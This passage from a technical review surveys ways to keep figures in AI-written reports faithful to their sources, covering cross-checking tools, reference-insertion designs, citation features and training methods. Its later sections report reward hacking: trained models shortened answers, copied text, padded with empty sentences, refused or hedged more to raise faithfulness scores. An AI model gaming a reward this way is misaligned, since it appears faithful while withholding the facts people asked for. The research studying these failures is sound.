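All of these results come from one benchmark in the computational and physical sciences. The precision estimate depends on 85 certified figures, which two of the study's authors labeled. They labeled 48 figures independently and agreed on 94% of them, after one had revised four labels to fit the written rules. But when that person relabeled 20 earlier figures without seeing the original labels, only 75% of the labels stayed the same, and every change was to "wrong source". The checker's true precision may therefore be a little lower than 92%.

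The program ignores whole numbers, because most of them are counts, years or item numbers. It would therefore skip "533 patients" and "$413 million", which readers of a medical or financial summary care about. It also needs result files with descriptive labels, and many office documents have nothing similar. It doesn't calculate anything, so it could look for revenue of $412.6 million in a results file, but wouldn't find the 8.6% growth rate unless someone had saved it there.

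### Checking financial documents against themselves

Financial reports repeat many of their figures, so comparing the copies is one way to find errors. *Towards automating Numerical Consistency Checks in Financial Reports* (2022) describes KPI-Check, which finds the same financial indicator in the text and tables of German reports and compares the values, allowing for differences in scale.

Pang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Document-Level Tabular Numerical Cross-Checking*, check the numbers in a document's tables against each other. In the mining company BHP's 2024 annual report, for example, net assets of $49,120 million appear in three tables. The difficulty is finding which numbers should agree. An auditor's report in their collection has about 8,800 numbers, and for every pair that describes the same fact there are more than 73,000 pairs that don't.

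The program CoFiTCheck first uses embeddings to discard most pairs of numbers. For each remaining pair, a language model then reads the two tables and decides whether the numbers describe the same fact. The program hides all the numbers at this stage so that the model can't simply match equal values, which would miss every inconsistency. On Chinese prospectuses, auditor's reports and annual reports, 87–93% of the pairs the program found were correct, and it found 87–92% of the true pairs.

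Those scores measure how well the program pairs numbers, not how well it finds errors. For annual reports, they imply about 70 wrong pairs per document. If the two values in a wrong pair differ, as they often would, the program reports an inconsistency that isn't there. Real inconsistencies are probably rare in published reports, so false alarms could easily outnumber them.

Pang and colleagues also report that an earlier program, AutoCheck, reduced auditing hours by 52–68%. Two of the five researchers work for Beijing PAI Technology, a company in this business, so an independent measurement would be useful.

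General language models have had trouble with similar work. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) gave models the financial statements of 43 large US companies, some with a planted error, and a checklist of relationships to verify. In nine of the 14 complete test runs, the model flagged 95–100% of the correct statements as wrong. One likely reason is that the statements left out some items, so even correct numbers didn't always add up. The best-calibrated model raised no false alarms and caught every planted error when the numbers were unrounded, but only 79% when they were realistically rounded.

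In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted 4,123 errors in 973 financial documents, mostly Chinese. Of the errors that required reasoning to detect, such as a growth rate given as 10.9% in the text and 5.7% in a table, GPT-4o found 57% and human reviewers found 44%. But only 28% of GPT-4o's flags were correct, compared with 85% of the human reviewers' flags. GPT-4o is now an old model, and it helped generate and screen the errors, which may have made them easier for it to find.

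Even a perfect comparison of the figures within a draft can't show that a figure matches its source. If an assistant copies the wrong margin into both the summary and the table, the two figures will match and the comparison won't catch the error.

### Narrowing the search to the right page

Tesseract Academy's *Provenance beats plausibility, but only if you scope it* (2026), a July 2026 test on company filings, shows how much the size of the source affects value matching. The page lists no individual author and includes advice for buyers of document software, so its publisher may have a commercial interest in the subject. Its numbers are still usable with some caution, because the code is public, the page includes methods that failed, and its starting data reproduce a published result.

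The data come from FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings from 2023. People had already labeled 2,400 answers by models of that time as correct, incorrect or refused. Tesseract Academy took the 1,617 answers that contained a figure, 31.2% of which were wrong, and tried several simple checks:

| An answer gets a flag if | Share of wrong answers caught | Share of flags that are right |
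|---|---|---|
| The figure isn't on the evidence page | 57.4% | 45.5% |
| The figure isn't anywhere in the filing | 3.6% | 27.3% |
| The figure isn't on the evidence page and can't be calculated from it | 0.4% | 22.2% |
| The answer includes arithmetic that is wrong | 4.0% | 90.9% |

A typical filing in this set contains 1,270 different numbers, compared with 69 on the evidence page. Searching the whole filing therefore finds a match for nearly any answer, right or wrong. Of the answers that the evidence-page check did not flag, 78.0% were correct, compared with 68.8% of all answers.

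That improvement depends on knowing the right page. Here the page number came from the benchmark, where a person had recorded which page contains the evidence. If an assistant cited the wrong page, the software would check that page and might well find the misattributed figure there.

The benchmark also contained errors. For 15 of the 51 questions with comparable numeric answers, its two files listed correct answers whose numbers differed by a factor of 100, such as 1.9% in one and 0.019 in the other. A program that ignored the unit could mark a correct percentage as wrong.

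Derived figures caused the most trouble. For 32 of those 51 questions, the correct answer isn't on the evidence page because it has to be calculated. This helps explain why more than half of the flags in the first row were false alarms. Tesseract Academy tried to avoid false alarms by accepting any figure that simple arithmetic could produce from the numbers on the page. But this rule accepted 629 of the 638 answers whose figure wasn't on the page, including hundreds of wrong ones.

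A page with 69 numbers has 4,692 ordered pairs of numbers, and each pair can be added, subtracted, multiplied or divided. Some combination will nearly always give the figure in the answer. The wrong growth rate of 7.9% in the running example would pass too, unless the program had the formula for revenue growth or got it from a drafting system that recorded it.

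## Can figures be inserted from the data instead of written by the model?

Figures can be inserted from the data if the source is available as labeled values. The model writes a reference, such as "revenue, 2025", and ordinary code either inserts the number or checks the one the model wrote. This also records during drafting where each figure came from, so nobody has to search for it afterwards. It largely prevents copying errors such as $421.6 million for $412.6 million. But the model can still refer to the wrong value, such as an operating margin from the wrong year, and in one design that figure would be marked "verified".

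### Field names in place of numbers

Long before language models, programs wrote routine reports by filling in templates. A person wrote a sentence with gaps, and the program put in the numbers. Such templates can rule out hallucinations, but they take a lot of work to write, suit only one kind of report and can sound robotic. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, had a language model write the template instead. Their method, SymGen, gives the model the data as named fields with values, and the model writes field names where the values belong. In simplified notation, a sentence from the running example would be:

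> Revenue was {revenue.2025} in 2025, with an operating margin of {margin.2025}.

A parser, a program that interprets this notation, replaces each field name with its value. The reader sees "$412.6 million" and "11.8%", and can hover over either number to see its field. If the model writes a field name that doesn't exist, "undefined" appears in the text.

The model can also put a calculation in a reference. In one of the paper's examples, a reference adds the fields for a basketball team's first two quarters to get its half-time score. In the running example, the model would write the growth rate as {(revenue.2025 − revenue.2024) / revenue.2024}, and the parser would do the arithmetic.

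Three of the researchers checked whether the references in summaries of 20 basketball games pointed to the correct field. With GPT-3.5, 99.77% did, and with GPT-4, 99.52%. For comparison, they used a program that searched the finished text for each value in the data and linked every match to that value's field. Only 35.4% of its links were correct for GPT-3.5 and 46.1% for GPT-4. The same small numbers recur throughout a box score, so a "5" in the text could be one player's rebounds or another's assists.

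This shows that it's much easier to record a reference during drafting than to reconstruct it later. The test didn't compare SymGen's summaries with ordinary ones, so it can't show whether SymGen's had fewer wrong numbers. It also checked only the references the model wrote, not numbers it typed as ordinary text. And the basketball data had clear field names, unlike the financial database in an earlier section, where "2022" could mean a year ending in 2023.

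### Does the text get worse?

Writing field names had mixed effects on the quality of the text. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tried two versions of SymGen. In the direct version, the model writes the field names as it drafts. In the indirect version, it writes normal text first and then rewrites it with field names, which takes about twice as many tokens. They used the indirect version only with GPT-4, because GPT-3.5 didn't follow the instructions reliably.

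The table gives BLEU scores, which measure, on a scale from 0 to 100, how closely the wording matches a reference text. The prompts included one or two examples.

| Task | Model | Ordinary drafting | Direct SymGen | Indirect SymGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies of fictional people | GPT-3.5 | 31.0 | 32.4 | Not used |
| Biographies of fictional people | GPT-4 | 32.4 | 36.8 | 37.6 |
| Basketball summaries | GPT-3.5 | 12.3 | 9.1 | Not used |
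| Basketball summaries | GPT-4 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 8.3 |

SymGen did better on the biographies and worse on the basketball summaries, which draw on far more fields. Broken references caused some of the weaker results, though at most 4% of outputs in any setup had one. BLEU is also a crude measure, since a good summary can use different words from the reference summary.

On 32 questions about companies' finances, GPT-3.5 gave 30 acceptable answers when it wrote normally but only 21 with SymGen. GPT-4 gave 30 normally and 28 with SymGen, so the unfamiliar format seems to reduce the number of acceptable answers less as models improve. Both models date from 2023, and current ones are much better at following a format, so the drop is probably smaller now.

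SymGen's calculations helped when the arithmetic was hard. On 200 school math problems with one number replaced by a large random one, GPT-4 solved 64.0% by reasoning in ordinary text, 75.0% with SymGen and 79.5% by writing a complete program. All three methods solved 95% of the original problems.

Inserting values should also help when the data contradict what a model learned in training. The researchers tested this with obituaries of famous scientists, some with altered facts. They had GPT-3.5 answer questions from each obituary and compared its answers with the data. Without examples in the prompt, 71.8% of the answers matched for SymGen and 69.1% for ordinary drafting. With two examples, ordinary drafting was slightly ahead, by 79.3% to 78.6%. Omitted facts counted as failures, and SymGen omitted slightly more, so the test doesn't separately measure how often a learned value replaced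 the one in the data.

### Checking the number that the model wrote

In Proof-Carrying Numbers, the model writes the number itself and code checks it before the reader sees it. Solatorio, who works at the World Bank, designed this protocol for chat assistants that retrieve statistics. Each retrieved value comes in a record called a claim. For the running example, one record might be:

| Identifier | Indicator | Entity | Time | Value | Unit | Metadata |
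|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| margin-2024 | Operating margin | The company | 2024 | 12.4 | % | Version of the table |

The model has to put every number from the data inside a tag with the record's identifier:

`In 2024, the operating margin was <claim id="margin-2024">12.4</claim>%.`

The verifier looks up the record and compares the two values. An organization chooses which of four matching rules to allow. Here *x* is the value in the draft, converted to the record's unit, and *v* is the value in the record:

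| Rule | The draft's value passes if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | x = v | 412.6 for 412.6 |
| Rounding to *d* decimal places | round(x, d) = round(v, d) | 413 for 412.6, with d = 0 |
| Alias | x × s = v for a permitted scale factor *s* | 412.6 for 412,600,000, with s = 1,000,000 |
| Tolerance | x is within a set amount or percentage of v, whichever is larger, and the text includes a word like "about" | "about 410" for 412.6, with a tolerance of 1% |

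Solatorio suggests requiring an exact match for drug doses, a match to one decimal place for economic growth, and a match within a tolerance for journalism. The organization that publishes the data could also supply its own rules, so that applications treat the same number consistently.

The reader then sees the number in one of three states:

- *Verified*: the number passes, and a mark beside it gives access to the source details.
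- *Bare*: the model didn't tag the number, so it appears without a mark.
- *Flagged*: the number is tagged but fails the check, so it appears with a warning.

A strict policy can flag correct figures. In Solatorio's demonstration, 5.69% for the Philippines' GDP growth got a warning because the policy required an exact match with the database's unrounded value. A policy that allowed rounding to two decimal places would have accepted the figure.

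### The rounding rule accepts too much

The rounding rule has the opposite problem. Suppose the source value is 5.7 and the policy allows rounding to whole numbers. A draft with "6" passes, as it should. But the rule rounds the draft's value too, so "6.4" also passes, as would any other value that rounds to 6, from 5.5 up to just under 6.5.

In the running example, 12.4 and 11.8 both round to 12, so under a whole-number policy the verifier would accept a 2025 margin of 12.4% even if the model had tagged it to the correct 2025 record. The rule from the first section avoids this by rounding only the source value. For a source value of 5.7, it would still accept "6" but reject "6.4".

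Rounding both values also means coarser rounding isn't always more lenient. If the source has 5.54 and the draft has 5.46, the figure passes at one decimal place because both round to 5.5. It fails at whole numbers because the source rounds to 6 and the draft to 5. Solatorio proves that relaxing a policy never removes a verified mark. This holds when an organization adds a rule to those it already allows, but not when it replaces rounding to one decimal place with rounding to whole numbers.

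### What the theorems prove

The main theorems are about when the verified mark can appear:

- If a number has the mark, some record matches it under the policy.
- If the model tags a number to a record and the two match, the number gets the mark.
- If the tag is missing, the record doesn't exist or the values don't match, the number doesn't get the mark.
- If the model types a check mark or the word "verified" into its answer, this has no effect, because the display software assigns the marks.

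These results follow almost directly from the verifier's definition, but they are still useful because persuasive wording can't get a model's output past the check. Publishers can also sign their records cryptographically, which makes it practically impossible to alter a record without the verifier detecting the change.

But none of the theorems is about the sentence around the number. Consider this draft:

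`In 2025, the operating margin was <claim id="margin-2024">12.4</claim>%.`

The verifier matches the 12.4 in the draft to the 12.4 in the 2024 record and marks the number as verified. The figure is wrong because the sentence is about 2025, but the verifier compares only the tagged value with the record. A reader could notice the year by opening the source details, but one who trusts the mark has less reason to look than if there were no mark.

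Units can go wrong in the same way. In Solatorio's sample prompt, the unit comes after the tag, so a verifier that checks only the tag's contents would also approve "$412.6 billion" if the record's value were 412.6 and its unit "$ million".

Here is how the two designs would handle the five wrong figures from the first section:

| Wrong figure | SymGen | Proof-Carrying Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 revenue of $421.6 million | Can't happen if the model uses a reference | Warning if tagged |
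| 2025 revenue of $412.6 billion | Can't happen if the field includes the unit | Verified if "billion" is outside the tag |
| 2025 operating margin of 12.4% | Happens if the model names the 2024 field | Verified if the model tags the 2024 record |
| Revenue growth of 7.9% | Happens if the model writes the wrong formula | No mark, like the correct 8.6% |
| Customer retention rate of 94% | "Undefined", unless the model types the number itself | No mark, or a warning if the model makes up a record |

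When the model writes both the number and the reference, an exact check can catch a wrong reference. If the model writes the correct 11.8% but tags the 2024 record, which contains 12.4%, the check produces a warning because the values don't match. With SymGen, the same wrong reference would put 12.4% in the draft without a warning.

Solatorio says that models in early experiments tagged numbers with "reasonable recall" but gives no rates. We therefore don't know how many figures in a real draft would be verified, bare or flagged.

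### Citations that contain arithmetic

Proof-Carrying Numbers doesn't cover derived figures, which Solatorio leaves to future work. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers them for a chatbot that analyzes clickstreams (records of what visitors do on a website).

The chatbot analyzes the data by calling a fixed set of functions, such as selecting visitors by country or counting how many reach each step of a purchase. The functions write their steps and results into a *reference table*, where every result has an identifier. The table therefore records what the software did, rather than the model's description of it.

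When the chatbot writes its answer, it puts each claim in a tag that lists the results behind it. The tag can join several results with arithmetic or comparison signs. In the paper's main example, a product manager asks where mobile shoppers from abroad run into trouble. The chatbot answers that in South Africa, 31.30% of users leave between adding an item to the cart and starting to check out. The tag for 31.30% contains:

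`cell-0-0-6 - cell-0-0-7`

The first result is that 67.3% of users added an item to the cart, and the second is that 36% reached the checkout. When the manager hovers over the figure, a panel shows that the software filtered the sessions to mobile, then to South Africa, counted the users at each step, and subtracted 36% from 67.3%.

The panel also shows that the 31.30% is a share of all South African mobile users, which the sentence leaves unclear. As a share of those who had put something in their cart, it would be 31.3 / 67.3, or about 46.5%. Someone who took 31.30% to be the share of that smaller group would badly underestimate the problem.

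This kind of record would expose the 7.9% growth rate in the running example because it shows the reviewer the formula. The listed signs don't include the parentheses a growth formula would normally need, but they should be easy to add.

A missing step can also show that a value has the wrong label. Suppose the chatbot writes that email brings in 45% of traffic from people aged 45–70, but the panel has no step that selects visitors by age. Then the 45% is probably the share for all ages.

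The model still writes the displayed number. The panel shows the calculated result, so a reader who opens it can compare the two, but the software doesn't insert that result into the sentence. Law and colleagues also built a fact-checking version, in which a second agent reruns the analysis and marks wrong claims in red. A red mark is therefore a judgment by a model that has the right numbers available, not a fixed check like Solatorio's.

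The method works only for analyses that the functions cover. The current set has nine operations, chosen with the help of an analyst at an e-commerce company. A developer could add others, such as growth rates or averages over several years. A later section covers human studies of both this design and SymGen.

### Quoting the source exactly

If the source is ordinary text, code can insert a passage instead of a number. Yeung, in *Deterministic Quoting*, describes how the medical device company Invetech does this:

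1. Software divides the documents into short passages and gives each one a unique reference.
2. The model writes an answer with quotations and their references.
3. The software discards the quoted text, because the model may have changed it.
4. It looks up each reference and displays the original passage in a blue box. If the reference doesn't exist, the quotation is invalid.

The text in the box never passes through the model, so its digits match the stored document exactly. But the model can choose the wrong passage, and it still writes the commentary outside the box.

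In a test with 60 cases, hallucinations in the commentary fell from 12% to 2% (about six cases), and the share of questions answered rose from 83% to 88% (about three cases). The method's developers ran the test, and the data aren't public, so this is weak evidence that quoting improves the rest of an answer.

Tables are a particular problem for this approach. If the software makes each row a passage, the quotation for the operating margin could be "Operating margin | 11.8% | 12.4%". Every digit is right, but without the years the reader can't tell whether "12.4% in 2025" is correct. The passage should therefore include the column headings and any note that gives the unit.

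### Citation features from AI companies

The large AI companies now offer citation features to developers who build on their models. The programmer Simon Willison points out that Anthropic's feature handles the hard parts of Yeung's method. But all of these features attach a source to text the model has written, rather than inserting figures into it.

Anthropic's *Citations* feature splits documents into sentences. The model's answer comes back in blocks, each of which can have a list of citations. Code extracts the quoted text from the document, along with its position or page number. In an earlier version of its documentation, Anthropic guaranteed that citations contain "valid pointers to the provided documents". The cited text may still not support the claim. For example, a draft could give the 2025 margin as 12.4% and correctly quote "The operating margin fell from 12.4% in 2024 to 11.8%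 in 2025".

A developer can also divide the source into custom blocks. For a table, the natural choice is one block per cell with its labels, such as "Operating margin, 2025: 11.8%", so that a citation points to one value and shows its year. For extracting data, Anthropic recommends asking for one line per field, because a model told to return only structured data may give few or no citations. The developer should check that every field has a value and a citation, since Anthropic guarantees neither. Scanned pages without extractable text can't be cited.

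OpenAI's *Citation Formatting* is a guide for developers building their own citations. They can have the model cite whole documents, blocks of text or ranges of lines. OpenAI recommends blocks for most systems, because line numbers are harder for the model and whole documents are too imprecise. The model writes a marker with the source's identifier, and the developer's code turns it into a link. The sample code checks that an identifier has the right format, but not that it belongs to a document the developer supplied, so the developer needs to add that check.

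OpenAI's ready-made search tool is less precise. In *File search*, the citations in an answer refer to files, and the tool returns the retrieved passages only if the developer asks for them. A link to a 200-page annual report is little help in checking one profit margin.

According to Google's *File search*, a response "may include" citations, which can give the file and page number but aren't guaranteed. A correct page number would at least narrow a search, as in the test on company filings in the previous section.

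Google Cloud also sells a separate check for finished text, *Check grounding with RAG*, which compares a draft with up to 200 reference passages and returns a score from 0 to 1, roughly the share of claims that have support. It treats each sentence as one claim, and a sentence that is partly wrong counts as unsupported. In the documentation's example about *Titanic*, "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet" gets no citation, even though Winslet was in the film. Like the other sentence-level checks described earlier, it doesn't show which figure is wrong.

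### How the designs compare

| Design | A number without a reference | Ordinary text as the source | Derived figures | A real value with the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SymGen | Appears as normal text | Someone must turn it into fields first | Code calculates them | Code inserts the wrong value |
| Proof-Carrying Numbers | Appears without a mark | Someone must turn it into records first | No mark | Gets the verified mark |
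| Reference table | Appears without a citation | Not supported | The citation contains the calculation | Reader can see it in the steps |
| Exact quotation | Appears outside the box | Works | Can quote only the inputs | Reader must compare the text with the quotation |
| AI companies' citations | May have no citation | Works, except for some scans | Can cite only the inputs | Reader must compare the text with the source |

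A developer can catch most untagged numbers by having code reject any draft with digits outside a reference. Yeung recommends something similar for answers that don't use the required quotations. The rule would need exceptions for dates and section numbers, and it would miss figures written as words, such as "revenue more than doubled".

Unstructured sources are harder to use because a person or a program has to extract the values from a document, such as an annual report, before SymGen or Proof-Carrying Numbers can use them. If a model misreads 412.6 as 421.6 during extraction, the wrong value goes into the record and passes every later check. The extracted values therefore need their own check against the original document.

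Tables with inconsistent labels also need some interpretation. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (2026) describes a system for clinical trial reports in which a language model matches table labels to the concepts the software expects, and fixed code then checks the numbers. This division of work is sensible because only the label matching requires interpretation. But if the model matches a label to the wrong concept, the code will check the wrong thing. The system also hasn't yet been adapted to real company reports, which have merged cells and footnotes that change what a number means.

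Wrong labels are the most serious gap, since more than 80% of the unsupported figures in the AI-written papers in the previous section were misattributed. SymGen's reference accuracy suggests that models rarely choose the wrong field when the field names are clear. Requiring an explicit reference may therefore reduce these errors, even though no code checks that the model chose the right field.

The code can write the label along with the number, so that the model no longer makes that choice. *Provenance Before Prose* (2026) does this for statistical reports. It compares two systems in which code writes all the numbers. In the first, the model reads the evidence and chooses which values fill the gaps in a template, so it can still put the 2024 margin in the gap for 2025. In the second, other software first fixes each claim's source, numbers and direction, and how strongly the report may state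 it. The model then writes only short passages to connect the claims. If its output is malformed or omits a required section, the system produces no report.

For the running example, the code would print "Operating margin, 2025: 11.8%" as a unit, so the model couldn't change the year. The connecting text could still be wrong, for example if the model incorrectly wrote that margins had improved. Someone also has to decide in advance which claims a report can contain, so this approach suits a quarterly report with the same figures every time much better than an assistant that has to answer any question.

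## Can models be trained to keep figures faithful?

Training is a partial solution. In the best recent experiments, it cut unsupported claims by more than a third. But those experiments counted claims and sentences, so they don't show how many wrong figures training would remove. One kind of training also made a model invent far more figures. Training matters most where code can't insert the numbers.

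There are three main ways to do it:

- *Supervised fine-tuning* gives the model example drafts and adjusts it so that it becomes more likely to write them.
- *Preference training* uses pairs of drafts from the same source, and makes the more faithful one more likely relative to the other. A common method is direct preference optimization (DPO).
- *Reinforcement learning* has the model write its own drafts, gives each one a score called a *reward*, and makes the high-scoring drafts more likely. The reward can come from a verifier.

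An older method leaves the model unchanged. *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) introduces HERMAN, a verifier for the quantities in a summary. A summarizer writes several candidates, HERMAN scores each one, and the software keeps the one with the best score. This could replace a draft that gives the 2025 operating margin as 12.4%, but only if another candidate has the correct figure, 11.8%, and HERMAN scores it higher. The summarizer also has to write several drafts for every request, whereas training is done once.

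### Fine-tuning on examples

Fine-tuning can backfire. Li and Liu, who found the stock phrases about cash flow described earlier, fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model. They trained one version on 1,000 examples of financial writing, such as summaries, and another on the same examples plus 500 questions about financial concepts and 2,000 calculations.

The models then summarized 240 inputs, of which 160 were synthetic and 80 came from real annual reports. Half of the inputs contained no absolute amounts, though some had percentages. Li and Liu counted the summaries with unsupported statements at three levels, from easiest to hardest to detect:

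| Unsupported statement | Example | Original model | Financial writing | Writing, concepts and calculations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount with a currency | "USD 1.3 billion" | 5.4% | 82.5% | 90.8% |
| Amount without a currency | "3.3 billion" | 3.3% | 34.6% | 45.8% |
| Quantitative claim without an amount | "revenue increased" | 17.9% | 3.8% | 13.3% |

(The abstract gives 98% where the table has 90.8%, but the detailed counts support 90.8%.)

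One input reported that data center revenue had grown 142% and gave no amounts. The original model repeated the 142%. After training on financial writing, the model reported revenue of $1.3 billion, growth of 13% and operating cash flow of $1,038 million.

The detection program makes mistakes when the source contains amounts. It flagged 14 of the original model's 40 summaries of real excerpts with amounts, although Li and Liu say those amounts were in the source. Inputs without amounts give a cleaner comparison, because any amount in the summary cannot have come from the input. The original model added a currency amount to 1 of its 120 summaries of these inputs, the version trained on financial writing to 116, and the version with calculations to 108.

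Li and Liu also conclude that training on calculations makes invention worse, but the evidence is weaker. The rise from 82.5% to 90.8% came entirely from synthetic inputs with amounts, where the rate rose from 58.8% to 95.0%. For the other three groups of inputs, it stayed the same or fell.

The results for claims without amounts are hard to interpret. Li and Liu attribute the original model's high rate to the program, which they say flagged faithful phrases like "remained stable". But they also say the program ignores such a word if it appears in the source. In a sample checked by two people, the program missed 16 of the 35 claims that both considered unsupported.

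Better arithmetic isn't enough to keep figures faithful. A version trained only on calculations got 32% of 50 problems right to within 1%, up from none, but the training examples covered style and calculation, not when to leave a number out.

The choice of training examples seems to matter a lot. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *RSAT*, trained six small models to answer questions about tables step by step and cite the cells behind each step. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 1,000 worked answers, and a program checked their format and whether the cited cells existed, but not whether the cells supported the steps. After fine-tuning, nearly all of the models' answers had the right format, but their average faithfulness score was only 0.22 out of 1.

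Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) made more checks in *MERIT*, which used images of tables. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro write 10,000 answers that cite each cell's row, column and value. GPT-5.5 then checked the cells, the steps and the final answer, and 8,025 answers passed. Fine-tuning on these raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five sets of questions from 76.1% to 84.5%. The two studies measured different things, so their results aren't directly comparable. Anyone preparing training examples should check that the source supports the figures in them.

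### Preference training

Preference training needs pairs of drafts. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) gets them by running detection tools on a clinical summary and having a model revise it. The revision, which has fewer hallucinations, becomes the preferred version.

For a table, a program could make training pairs by changing one figure in a correct draft, such as 11.8% to 12.4%. The two drafts would differ only in that figure, so the model couldn't learn to prefer the correct one for any other reason.

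Training on ordinary preference pairs can teach a model to copy more from its source. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, used DPO to train Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, to prefer answers with more supported sentences. The share of its words copied from the source in long runs rose from 39% to 53%, and its answers shrank from 74 words to 56. When both answers in each training pair copied about equally, the share still rose to 45%.

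Some researchers train models to cite sources more accurately. *SelfCite* (2025) describes a way to do this without human labels. In its comparison, GPT-4o's citations averaged 65.6 out of 100 on a combined measure of precision and recall, so existing models had plenty of room to improve.

### Reinforcement learning with an automatic check

In the most common form of reinforcement learning in these studies, called GRPO, the model writes a group of drafts for the same request, often eight. The software compares each draft's reward *r* with the rest of the group:

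A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes drafts with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. Researchers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

If the correct answer is known, a simple rule can supply the reward for training. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) generated four kinds of short question with answers that software can check, and trained models on short and long answers at the same time. They report large improvements on 11 other tasks and better results than GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1.

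Long drafts are harder to score. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used the simplest possible reward. Software retrieves web pages related to an answer, and a verifier looks for contradictions. The answer gets 1 if there are none and 0 if there is even one. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, with a general measure of answer quality (a win rate from a judge model) in the last column:

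| Training | Incorrect claims in long answers | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| Fine-tuning on the most accurate of eight answers | 60.9% | 55.7 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 53.0 |
| Reward for general quality | 65.4% | 55.0 |
| Reward for the share of correct claims | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 37.5% | 53.9 |

The all-or-nothing reward worked best, mostly by removing wrong claims. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. When rewarded for the share of correct claims, the model drifted toward vague, obviously true statements, which probably explains the drop in quality.

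One weakness of this reward for drafting from a source is that it penalizes contradictions but not missing support. An invented customer retention rate of 94% would go unpenalized if the source table doesn't mention retention, because nothing in the table contradicts it.

It also gives little information if most drafts contain an error. In the earlier example, with 20 figures and a 4.4% error rate per figure, about 41% of drafts have no errors, which is enough to learn from. If the error rate were 20%, only about 1% of drafts would have no errors, so in most groups of eight, every draft would score 0 and the model would learn nothing from them.

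### A reward for each figure

Scoring each figure separately avoids the second problem. The simplest reward is

R = T / n

where *n* is the number of figures in the draft and *T* is the number that are traceable. Suppose someone asks for 2025 revenue, its growth and the 2025 operating margin. A model can raise *R* without getting more figures right, for instance by leaving out the margin or adding an easy figure that nobody requested. A better reward starts from a list of the *K* figures requested:

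R′ = (C − λW) / K

*C* is the number of requested figures that the draft gives correctly, *W* is the number of untraceable figures, and λ sets the penalty for each untraceable figure. The table uses λ = 1.

| Draft | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue rose 8.6% to $412.6 million in 2025, with an operating margin of 11.8%. | 1 | 1 |
| Revenue rose 8.6% to $412.6 million in 2025, with an operating margin of 12.4%. | 0.67 | 0.33 |
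| Revenue rose 8.6% to $412.6 million in 2025. | 1 | 0.67 |
| Revenue rose sharply in 2025. | 1, if no figures means no errors | 0 |
| Revenue rose 8.6% to $412.6 million in 2025, with an operating margin of 12.4%. Revenue in 2024 was $380.1 million. | 0.75 | 0.33 |

With *R′*, leaving out the margin is better than getting it wrong but worse than getting it right. As with the penalty for wrong guesses described earlier, including a margin that has probability *p* of being right is only worthwhile when

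p > λ / (1 + λ)

That is 50% for λ = 1 and 90% for λ = 9. A hospital might want the higher penalty for drug doses, even though its drafts would then have more gaps.

Preparing the list takes the most work, because a person or program has to make one for every training request. The model also gets no credit for an important figure that isn't on the list. If the source lacks a requested figure, "not in the source" has to count as correct.

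Both formulas also depend on the verifier checking what each number describes. If it only compares values, as in Proof-Carrying Numbers, the margin from the wrong year gets full credit.

### Shorter, emptier and vaguer drafts

*R′* is only an illustration, but the ways of exploiting *R* are real. Pham and colleagues rewarded Qwen3.5-9B for the share of its sentences that the source supported, then tried two common remedies. An empty sentence here is one that follows from the question alone, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song.

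| Training | Reward | Words per answer | Words copied | Empty sentences | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 74 | 38.8% | 21.5% | 6.1% |
| Share of supported sentences | 98.9 | 14 | 72.8% | 18.1% | 0% |
| With a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3 | 60 | 39.2% | 28.5% | 14.7% |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 37 | 11.8% | 67.4% | 64.5% |

Every version raised the reward, but the answers contained fewer of the expected facts. The plain reward led to very short answers made mostly of copied text. The drift penalty stopped the extra copying but more than doubled refusals. With the copying penalty, the model declined most questions.

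According to Pham and colleagues, Huang and colleagues rewarded models in 2024 for each sentence the source supported, but did not check whether the model had copied the sentence. Pham and colleagues' method gives a sentence credit only if the source supports it and it is neither mostly copied nor empty. It also compares each sentence with all the sentences in the group, so a bad sentence gets no credit for appearing in a good answer.

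Across four models and five sets of questions, this typically cut the error rate of sentences the models wrote themselves by 38% and raised the number of supported sentences by 46%. When people checked one model's answers, the improvement was smaller, with the share of unsupported sentences falling from 33.2% to 24.8%.

However, the trained models refused less often even when the source didn't contain the answer, which could mean more invented figures. The method also wouldn't stop a model from writing "revenue rose sharply", because that sentence isn't copied, doesn't follow from the request, and arguably has support in the table. A reward can discourage such wording by requiring the growth rate. Detecting vague claims directly would be less reliable, judging by how many Li and Liu's program missed.

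Rewarding faithfulness more heavily can also make a model hedge. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) varied the weight of a faithfulness reward for medical questions:

| Weight | Evidence score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.7 | 74.6% |
| 0.5 | 82.6 | 75.1% |
| 1.0 | 86.2 | 74.1% |

The first half of the increase brought most of the benefit. At the highest weight, the model hedged more and accuracy fell slightly.

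Rewarding faithful sentences can also encourage padding. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), each faithful sentence of a model's reasoning earned 1 point and each unfaithful one lost 1 point, and the model began to write correct sentences that added nothing. Penalizing sentences that resemble earlier ones discourages this, but a penalty that counts every similar sentence also punishes useful steps in long reasoning, such as calculating the same ratio for several years.

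### Citing the wrong entry

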